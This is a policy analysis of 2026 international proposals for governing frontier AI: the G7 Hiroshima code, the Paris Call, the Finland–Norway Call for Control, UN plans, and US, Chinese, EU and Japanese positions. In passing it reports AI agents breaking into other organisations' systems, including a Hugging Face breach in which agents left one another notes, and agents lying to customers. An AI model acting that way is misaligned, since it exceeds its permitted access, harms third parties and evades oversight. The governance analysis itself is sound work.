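**Outsiders could measure results.** Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their emissions in a standard form every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is currently one of them, because developers choose which safety results to publish and the tests change along with the models, so nobody could compile a ten-year series like the one for toxic emissions. Some simpler figures would stay comparable for longer, such as the number of times a developer's models entered other people's systems without permission.

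Responsible Care's certification had disappointing results, and the White House Accord could have the same problem. The certifiers mainly examined whether a company had the right management system, but a company can have an excellent system and still pollute. The Accord's outside assessors will likewise examine a company's controls, so someone also needs to count the failures.

**Companies had a reason of their own to comply.** Responsible Care did best at reducing accidents, which are expensive for the firms that have them. By the same logic, AI developers should be fairly willing to protect their model weights from theft and to fix agents that lie to paying customers. They have much less reason to hold back a profitable model that is dangerous mainly to other people, so a voluntary code is likely to be weakest where the public most needs it.

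A shared reputation can help a voluntary code work, since one company's disaster may lead to new rules for the whole industry. But it can also tempt the industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the chemical industry set up its programme, an accident at one company did less harm to the others, so members benefited whether or not they had become cleaner.

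**The number of companies was small.** In theory, small groups cooperate more easily, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and has more trouble hiding a failure to cooperate. The best example is American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In research cited by King and Lenox, Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

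Even fewer companies develop frontier AI, but the nuclear operators had two other advantages. Regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. AI companies compete fiercely, and no US regulator can yet shut down a model in this way. The EU's AI Office comes closer because it can restrict access to the European market.

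FAO members had decades to improve their pesticide code because the same pesticides stayed on sale. They adopted a weak code in 1985, improved it in 1989 and made it binding in 2004. If governments kept a similar list of dangerous AI models, most of the entries would be obsolete before governments agreed on them. A code for AI would work better if it applied to developers, as the private security code applies to companies, or to any model that reaches a certain level of capability. The security code had an association to check compliance within three years, which suggests that setting up checks does not have to take as long as negotiating a treaty.

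**Governments accepted the forum.** FAO's members asked for the pesticide code and adopted it themselves. The EU wrote its space code before seeking agreement, and it failed because countries that had no part in writing it objected. The Hiroshima code has avoided this so far, partly because the G7 could publish it without anyone else's consent and partly because it asks nothing of other governments. If the G7 tried to turn it into a code for all the main AI powers, countries that had no part in writing it could raise the same objection.

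## What have governments proposed since the Hiroshima code?

In 2026 governments made several proposals on advanced AI, which differ mainly in what they would create. The G7 wants comparable risk assessments. France's Paris Call would add a shared way of testing models and a public store of results. Finland and Norway want UN members to consider a new international institution, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a global framework by late 2027.

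None of the sponsors has proposed scrapping the Hiroshima code. The two G7 texts would extend it, while the Paris Call and the coalition of allies that company heads urged in June would exist alongside it. A UN institution or framework could replace it, because a text that nearly every state had helped to write would make the G7's version largely redundant.

| Date (2026) | Proposal and sponsor | Who backed it | What it would create or require | Who would check | Link to the Hiroshima code |
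|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Ministers' declaration, G7 | All G7 members | Talks on comparable risk assessments | Nobody | Extends it through the Reporting Framework |
| 17 June | US-led coalition, urged by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Canada in favour; no signatures | Rules and standards shaped by the US and its allies | Not settled | Beside it |
| 21 September | Call for Control, Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing before release, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluators; later perhaps the institution | Could replace it |
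| 20 October | Chair's statement, French G7 presidency | No signatures | A coordinated approach to risks and incidents, perhaps a high-level group | Nobody | Extends it |
| 9 November | Paris Call, France | 6 governments and 10 companies at launch | A common evaluation framework, a public repository, early warning | National authorities and outside evaluators | Beside it, but builds on it |
| 23 November | Global framework, UN secretary-general | Open to all states; no text yet | A framework for managing AI risks within a year | Independent oversight | Could replace it |

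### What the G7 has done with its own process

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. AI security was one of four priorities in their declaration (G7, 2026), along with AI adoption by smaller firms, the resources that digital technology uses, and children's safety online.

The ministers commended the revised Reporting Framework and called it a key platform for bringing companies' and governments' approaches to risk closer together. They did not mention the code of conduct by name.

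The main new step on AI risk was a plan for talks with the OECD and members of the international network of AI safety institutes on making risk assessment frameworks more comparable. If one developer rates a model's hacking ability as "High" and another puts a similar model on level 3 of its own scale, a government cannot easily tell which model is more dangerous. But the ministers promised only to "initiate discussions", and France's presidency ends in December.

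They were also cautious about the risks, listing design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not loss of control. They wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", whereas the G7 had written "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in 2023.

When the ministers met again online on 20 October, several companies had already disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The chair's statement did include behaviour that could lead to loss of control. However, it comes from the presidency, so it is weaker evidence than the May declaration of what all the members accept.

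The statement's most concrete idea was a dedicated high-level group. 春夏冬 lists the four existing G7 channels that such a group could connect:

- a working group of digital and technology officials;
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7.

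If a model broke into the payment systems of several large banks, all four channels would have a reason to act, and they might well duplicate or contradict one another. A high-level group could coordinate them, which would matter most when a problem was spreading quickly. The ministers considered the group as one of several options but did not decide to create it.

The group would mainly help governments react to an emergency. To change what developers do beforehand, it would also have to decide what they must report and how soon. The ministers discussed rapid reporting, according to Jiji Press, but the G7 has not set a time limit.

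For most of the other work, the chair favoured existing channels, such as the network of institutes, the OECD, international and European standards organisations and the Reporting Framework, over new bodies. Developers would cooperate voluntarily. 春夏冬 argues that this suits Japan, because a new organisation would start with a struggle over who designs and leads it, while Japan already has a central role in the Hiroshima process. Japan also offered to spread the G7's approach through the Friends Group, which had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August.

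The drawback is that few countries take part in the discussion. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the October meeting, but only for the item on children's safety online. The G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security among themselves.

### A coalition of allies: the Évian summit

Some of the most ambitious proposals came from company heads at the G7 summit in Évian. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports on a closed lunch on 17 June with Trump, Macron and other leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum on testing. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

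One practical argument for American leadership is that most frontier developers are American and are more likely to follow rules that Washington backs. A small group of allies could also agree much faster than the UN. But a coalition led by the United States is unlikely to attract China, the other main AI power. Even if it produced good common tests for American, European and Japanese developers, it could leave out every Chinese developer.

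Macron called for democracies to work together more closely. According to cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel*, he said some of them would start building a cooperation platform in the following months to set common standards, including for cybersecurity. One of his aims was to keep powerful AI away from authoritarian governments and people who might threaten other countries' security. He spoke soon after the US government ordered Anthropic to block some of its most advanced software.

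The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The name and timing suggest that it was about which countries could get access to the most capable models. If so, it differed from the Hiroshima code, which covers how developers test and manage their models, not who may use them.

Access could still be a strong incentive, because a government that wants the best models for its hospitals and cyber defences has a good reason to accept the safety rules that come with them. But this arrangement gives the country that controls access great power over the others, and they might reasonably worry that it would use that power to pursue trade or foreign policy goals instead of safety.

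### The Paris Call

Macron followed up on the Évian talks with a meeting on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that about 50 people took part, including leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, company heads such as Altman and Amodei, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

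Governments wrote the Hiroshima code for developers to follow. By contrast, governments, companies and civil society groups all signed the Paris Call, and each made commitments in it. The signatories said they were building on earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and the Call for Control.

| Subject | Hiroshima code (2023) | Paris Call (2026) |
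|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and independent testing, with methods left to the developer | A common framework with shared standards, tools and methods, still to be written |
| Publishing results | A transparency report for each significant release | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, plus a public repository |
| Incidents | Developers "work towards" sharing information | Stronger early warning and incident reporting; possibly a new international mechanism |
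| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Developers set up ways to interrupt its operation |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing specific | Governments open secure, confidential channels |
| Large-scale harm | Nothing on who is liable | Governments clarify who is responsible, including across borders |
| Oversight | Nobody | National authorities, with independent evaluation |

#### A common way to test models

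The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of more autonomous models, including loss of control. The Hiroshima code also covers most of these dangers but has no agreed tests for them.

They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the repository could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

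This may be the most useful idea in the Call. A country without its own AI safety institute could see how others had tested a model and perhaps repeat the tests. Researchers could also follow results over several years if developers kept reporting some of the same measures.

A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help somebody build one, so there are good reasons to keep some results private. But if a company decides which of its results are sensitive, it might also call an embarrassing result sensitive. An outside evaluator or a national institute could decide instead, which would leave less room for abuse.

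The repository could also add to the paperwork that common rules are supposed to reduce. OpenAI, for example, already reports through the OECD, has duties to the EU's AI Office and must publish a safety framework under California law. If the Paris signatories invent another format, their results may be no easier to compare than existing ones. They have promised to use existing frameworks, so they could avoid this by building on the OECD's form and website.

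#### Accountability

The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. What this requires depends on the country, although it sounds firmer than the Hiroshima code. In the EU, developers must comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office checks that they do. The US federal government has no comparable safety law for frontier models, so the promise requires much less of developers there.

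Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Paris Call allows for this and could give countries common tests while they still disagree about what should happen when a model fails one.

Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to making it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them. They also promised stronger internal oversight and ways to interrupt a model's operation. The promise about interruption is hard to apply to open-weight models. The signatories Mistral and Black Forest Labs have released such models, and Hugging Face, which also signed, hosts many of them.

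Governments made promises of their own, which the Hiroshima code did not include. They plan secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could partly offset the weakness of self-reporting, since staff may know about problems the company left out of its public documents. Governments also promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including in another country. That would help victims and give companies a better idea of what they might owe. But governments would have to change their laws to deliver much of this, and the promise leaves open whom they would hold responsible.

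#### Early warning

The signatories also committed to better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They will study whether this needs a new international mechanism.

The breach of Hugging Face shows how a warning system might help. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another notes in May, but OpenAI announced the breach in July, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. With an earlier warning, other developers could have learned that agents were able to organise themselves this way. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both now signed the Paris Call.

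However, a warning system can only pass on what somebody has noticed. OpenAI would have had to find the notes, recognise that they were serious and be willing to admit the problem before it knew how the episode would end. Companies may be more willing to admit problems early if the first report goes confidentially to other developers and governments, with a public account later.

As Stanciuc pointed out in November, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and they promised outside testing only "where appropriate". Libnanews reports that the French presidency did not mention penalties in its announcement. The Call is therefore closer to a work programme than a finished code. Its success will depend on whether someone writes the evaluation framework and opens the repository.

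#### From six governments to 18 leaders

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed on 9 November. All of them except France had already backed the Call for Control. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries were not on the first list of signatories.

The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They range from OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the world's most capable models, to Synthesia, which makes software for producing videos with AI presenters. Of the six companies that had signed the White House Accord in September, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted at the launch that the United States,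 China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters of the Call for Control. The number of countries could be slightly lower, since Finland, for instance, has both its president and its prime minister on the list. Even so, government support had grown much faster than company support.

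The repository and the warning system would be more useful if more governments joined, since incidents can happen anywhere. But for the evaluation framework, Google's signature would probably matter more than those of additional governments.

### A new international institution: the Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in New York on 21 September. The text from the President of Finland lists 22 names, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among the first signatories, which also included Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

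The signatories want companies to take steps similar to those in the Hiroshima code, but they want testing before release to be mandatory. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This last demand is a useful addition because the Hiroshima code offers little to countries that use frontier models but cannot test them.

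The biggest proposal is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" with three functions:

- setting standards;
- enabling verification, so that states could check whether others were keeping to the standards;
- convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

No body performs the third function today, and it could be valuable even without any power to punish. Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into almost any computer network. A rule agreed beforehand would require governments to meet, so they would not have to argue first about whether the situation was serious enough. But they would need to agree on the threshold, and somebody would have to tell the institution that a model had crossed it. If a company uses a model only internally, the company may be the only one that knows it has crossed the threshold.

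Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call itself creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Call does not ask for slower development either.

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it is linked to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN.

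This flexibility makes it easier to sign the Call, but it also puts off the hardest decision, which is who would take part. An institution run by European and middle-sized powers could still share expertise and publish tests, but it would have much less chance of verifying what happens inside American or Chinese laboratories than one that included both the United States and China.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer hacking, and to threaten company heads with prison or their companies with fines in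 the billions.

Spielkamp is right that existing law can be used sooner than a treaty, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows. But hacking laws do not specify which tests a developer should run before training or releasing a model. Governments can also enforce their laws while they negotiate, so the objection applies mainly to treating negotiations as a substitute for enforcement.

The initiative has continued since September, with leaders from 31 countries joining an online meeting on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Experts from interested countries are to study ways of making AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania, which was not among the first signatories, took part and offered its expertise, perhaps through groups on particular subjects. The talks were at an early stage but had attracted more countries than the original Call.

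### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every government can discuss how to respond. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel published its brief on loss of control the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, according to WAM. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged outside experts, including people at frontier companies and safety institutes, to work with the panel. The panel will probably need their help, because the companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models.

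The panel could give a code scientific support from a wider range of countries than the G7 can. If experts from many countries agree that a capability is dangerous, a government will find it harder to dismiss the warning as an attempt by rivals to hold it back. But the General Assembly asked the panel to inform policy, not prescribe it, so governments would still have to decide which rules follow from its findings.

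Guterres asked governments to move faster at a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He called for a globally inclusive framework within a year to manage AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Macron argued at the same summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering markets.

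The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted credible, independent oversight and accountability for the companies, as with the makers of aircraft and medicines. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility.

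Guterres's proposal is the most likely to replace the Hiroshima code if it succeeds. It would cover much the same ground and address the complaint that most countries have had no say. But Guterres has no power to make states negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to continue the work for nearly all of the year he allowed.

A year is also very little time. Governments took two years to negotiate the pesticide treaty, even though a voluntary version was already in place. They might agree on a short non-binding text on common baselines by November 2027, especially if they borrowed from the Hiroshima code and the Paris Call. Independent oversight would be much harder to agree on, because states would have to decide who may inspect what.

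The Global Dialogue could host part of the discussion, but the General Assembly set it up to exchange views, not to negotiate rules. Governments would probably need to give it a new mandate or start a separate process. They would be wise to settle this early, since the space code failed partly because states could not agree on the mandate and process for negotiating it.

### The European proposal of December and the meetings planned for 2027

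The newest proposal came from Brussels on 1 December, when EU ministers called for closer cooperation on AI safety and a global agreement. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico, reports that Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate the agreement. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models. This resembles the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but a government would be asking every developer for it.

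France's digital minister wanted Europe to play an important part in designing safety rules, while Estonia's stressed a shared understanding of new risks, including autonomous weapons. Both seem to have been giving their own views, not an agreed EU position. The agreement has not been drafted, so it is too early to tell whether it would be binding or how it would relate to the Hiroshima code.

EU leaders had discussed the same subject in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said the EU's experience with the AI Act would let it help shape international standards at the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027, which would be a natural time to decide whether the EU wants to start negotiations and in which forum.

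The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI at the forefront of the discussions. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but still includes both the United States and China, so it could be a good place to try out a limited text, for example on reporting serious incidents. The United States takes over the G7 from France the same year, so it will have a large say in whether the high-level group from October is formed and whether the talks on comparable risk assessments continue.

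## Why do governments disagree about rules for advanced AI?

Governments disagree about who should write the rules for advanced AI, whether the rules should be binding, and which dangers they should cover. The dispute over who writes them is probably the hardest to settle, because China wants the UN to have the central role and the United States opposes global AI regulation. Their views of the dangers are closer. In November 2026 officials from both countries said humans should stay in control of AI, though they gave differing accounts of what the two presidents had agreed.

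### The United States: national rules and chosen partners

Most frontier developers are American, so a global regulator would give many governments that have no such companies a say over what these developers do. If China then ignored the rules, the countries that obeyed them could lose their lead over it. President Trump has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

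The administration also argues that existing regulators are better able to judge AI in the fields they know. A medicines regulator, for example, could assess software that diagnoses patients. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that "use-case and sector-specific regulation best allows adoption", MeriTalk reported. This approach works well for particular uses of AI but less well for a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks, because that ability doesn't belong to any one sector.

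At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later said that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

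Five months later the United States did sign a global text, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. The EU and more than 80 countries signed it, including China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom. The declaration is not binding and requires very little of its signatories. It supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, which is close to what the administration wanted. Its seven subjects include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, and training for workers. The United States and China had also both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which focused much more on safety.

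In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set out security measures against harm from the most advanced models but imposed no mandatory rules on their developers (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*). Ten days later, citing national security, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its two most advanced models (Clubic, *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA*). The suspension order went far beyond anything in the Hiroshima code, and it shows that the administration is willing to control AI when it makes the decision itself.

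Trump's tone softened in the autumn. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

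Bloomberg quoted the phrase as "robust regulation", but several other outlets reported the first word as "globalist". A president who opposes globalist regulation could still accept strong American rules or an agreement with a few chosen governments, though the rest of the quoted sentence is broad enough to rule out both.

#### Pax Silica and the other partnerships

The administration prefers partnerships that it leads. The main one is Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and frontier models. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology and to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies. They make no promises about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

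On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers technology security and supply chains. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No EU country signed. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also backed the Call for Control in September. Governments can therefore join an American partnership and still want a global institution.

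The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and joint exports of AI technology. Like Pax Silica, it is mainly about growth and security of supply. These partnerships could eventually include safety rules, because access to American models and chips gives other countries a strong incentive to accept them, but so far the United States has not used the partnerships that way.

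#### The G7 presidency in 2027

The United States will chair the G7 in 2027 and set its agenda, so the administration could end the idea of a high-level group on AI security by not taking it up. It could also use the group to speed up warnings about hacking, which worries Washington as much as anyone. Given its recent choices, the administration will probably pay more attention to access for trusted partners and supply chain security than to common safety tests.

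It could not easily undo the Hiroshima process, because the other members also endorsed the code and the OECD runs the Reporting Framework with its own staff. But a year without political support would make it harder to persuade companies such as Meta and xAI to report.

### China: the UN at the centre

China is not a member of the G7 and had no part in writing the Hiroshima code, and its companies probably cannot report under it. China's leaders argue that AI will affect all countries, so all of them should have a say in the rules, and that the UN is therefore the natural place to write them.

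In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" and for helping poorer countries develop their own AI. He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which was clearly aimed at American limits on chip exports.

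China has practical as well as principled reasons for this position. It can count on many friendly governments at the UN, and a consensus rule would let it block anything it disliked. Xi did not mention independent testing or inspection, which Guterres and the supporters of the Call for Control consider essential.

It is unclear how far Xi shares other governments' fears about losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that his remarks at the conference were his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. But she warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a real change in posture, now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. She also says that China still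 places only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses mainly on how people use them.

#### From an action plan to a new organisation

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as an "international public good". It calls for systems for testing AI for risks and for countries to share information about threats, with the UN as the main channel. These aims overlap a good deal with actions 1 and 4 of the Hiroshima code.

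China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn as a body that could set governance rules, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, which makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

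Waico's founders included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026), but no G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Its legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

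Setting up a separate organisation in Shanghai is in some tension with the argument that the UN should lead. Asked about this in July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China had always favoured governance within the UN framework and that the organisation's members would follow the purposes of the UN Charter (Webull (2026)). The founding agreement treats the UN as the central platform, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals.

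WAICO does not yet seem to compete with the Hiroshima code. Клерк.ру lists its tasks as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. These tasks are closer to those of a development agency than a safety regulator. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

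In November China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The Trump administration is very unlikely to accept, because it objects to global governance even in bodies it helped to found.

### The European Union: codes that match its law

The EU already has binding rules, so a developer that sells in Europe must obey the AI Act whatever the G7 or the UN recommends. If an international code is weaker than the Act, the developer has to follow two sets of expectations, and it can cite the weaker one as proof that the EU demands too much. Meta made a similar objection to the EU's own code of practice. If an international code has roughly the same requirements as the Act, the developer could use one set of tests and reports for both.

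European companies would benefit too. Mistral has to meet the EU's requirements wherever its competitors are based, so it gains if Canada, Japan or the United States expects similar work from developers there. The AI Office's job would also be easier. It has a small staff, and companies in California and China hold most of the information it needs about frontier models. Those companies would have fewer grounds to resist its questions if their own governments were asking them too.

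Dependence on foreign technology makes this more urgent for the EU. When the European Commission proposed support for European chips and cloud computing in June 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and energy grids, Scott reports. The American order to Anthropic came nine days later. Clubic reports that Macron warned the other leaders at Évian that Washington could cut off access overnight. He called regulation "imperative" and criticised the American restrictions, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

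Governments outside the EU have reasons to be wary of a code that follows European law. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet that they make AI safer. These countries also had no vote on the AI Act, so a code that copied it would invite the same objection that helped defeat the EU's space code.

### Japan: why the host of the Hiroshima process did not sign in Paris

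Japan launched the Hiroshima process and still promotes it, but it did not sign the Paris Call on 9 November. Its government shared the concerns behind the Call. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting online and told participants that cyberattacks and loss of control were new cross-border security challenges (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*).

Japan's official explanation, from chief cabinet secretary Minoru Kihara, was that nobody should prejudge any specific approach at this stage, El Balad reported. He also said the government was still considering its response, so Japan could sign later.

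In her own post about the meeting, Takaichi wrote that governments should further discuss the various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. She described the Hiroshima process as the working common basis for AI governance and promised to press other countries to use it. She added that Japan was reviewing its own rules, including its AI law.

That law took full effect in September 2025. It promotes research and use, with no penalties for developers. Signing the Paris Call, with its promise of "strict compliance" with official safety standards, would have partly settled a question that Japan's government was still reviewing. This is probably the main reason for Japan's caution, although neither Takaichi nor Kihara said so.

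Japan may also have wanted to avoid taking sides between Paris and Washington. It signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration six days later. Another possible motive is that a successful Paris framework could reduce the importance of the Hiroshima process, to which Japan has devoted more than three years of diplomacy. Both motives are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

Japan is willing to accept some binding agreements. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which the United States and the EU had already signed, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Signs 1st Int'l Treaty on AI*. The treaty lets each party choose whether to apply its obligations directly to companies or take other measures instead. Japan wanted much the same freedom in Paris. The Tokyo developer Sakana AI signed the Paris Call even though the Japanese government did not, which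 suggests that at least one Japanese company found its contents acceptable.

Takaichi wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. The government could use it to connect the two texts, for instance by offering the Reporting Framework as the standard format for the results the Paris signatories publish.

### Developing countries: a voice and computing power

Many developing countries use frontier models but have no part in making them. If a model helps criminals attack a bank in one of these countries, local people are harmed, while the developer and its regulator are on another continent. The governments of these countries therefore want a say in the rules and enough computing power to build and test AI themselves.

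Some governments understandably complain that they have too little say in the rules. Only seven countries and the EU took part in writing the G7's code. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, was meant to help, and its organisers stressed that every government had a seat, according to Inegbedion's *The fever in Geneva*. But governments only exchange views there, and a seat gives them less influence if the decisions are made in Washington, Brussels and Beijing.

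Computing power is even more unequally distributed. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the United States, China and the EU control nearly all of it. A government without enough computing power cannot repeat a developer's safety tests, even if the developer publishes every detail.

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists fund shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They wanted safety as well as access, and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

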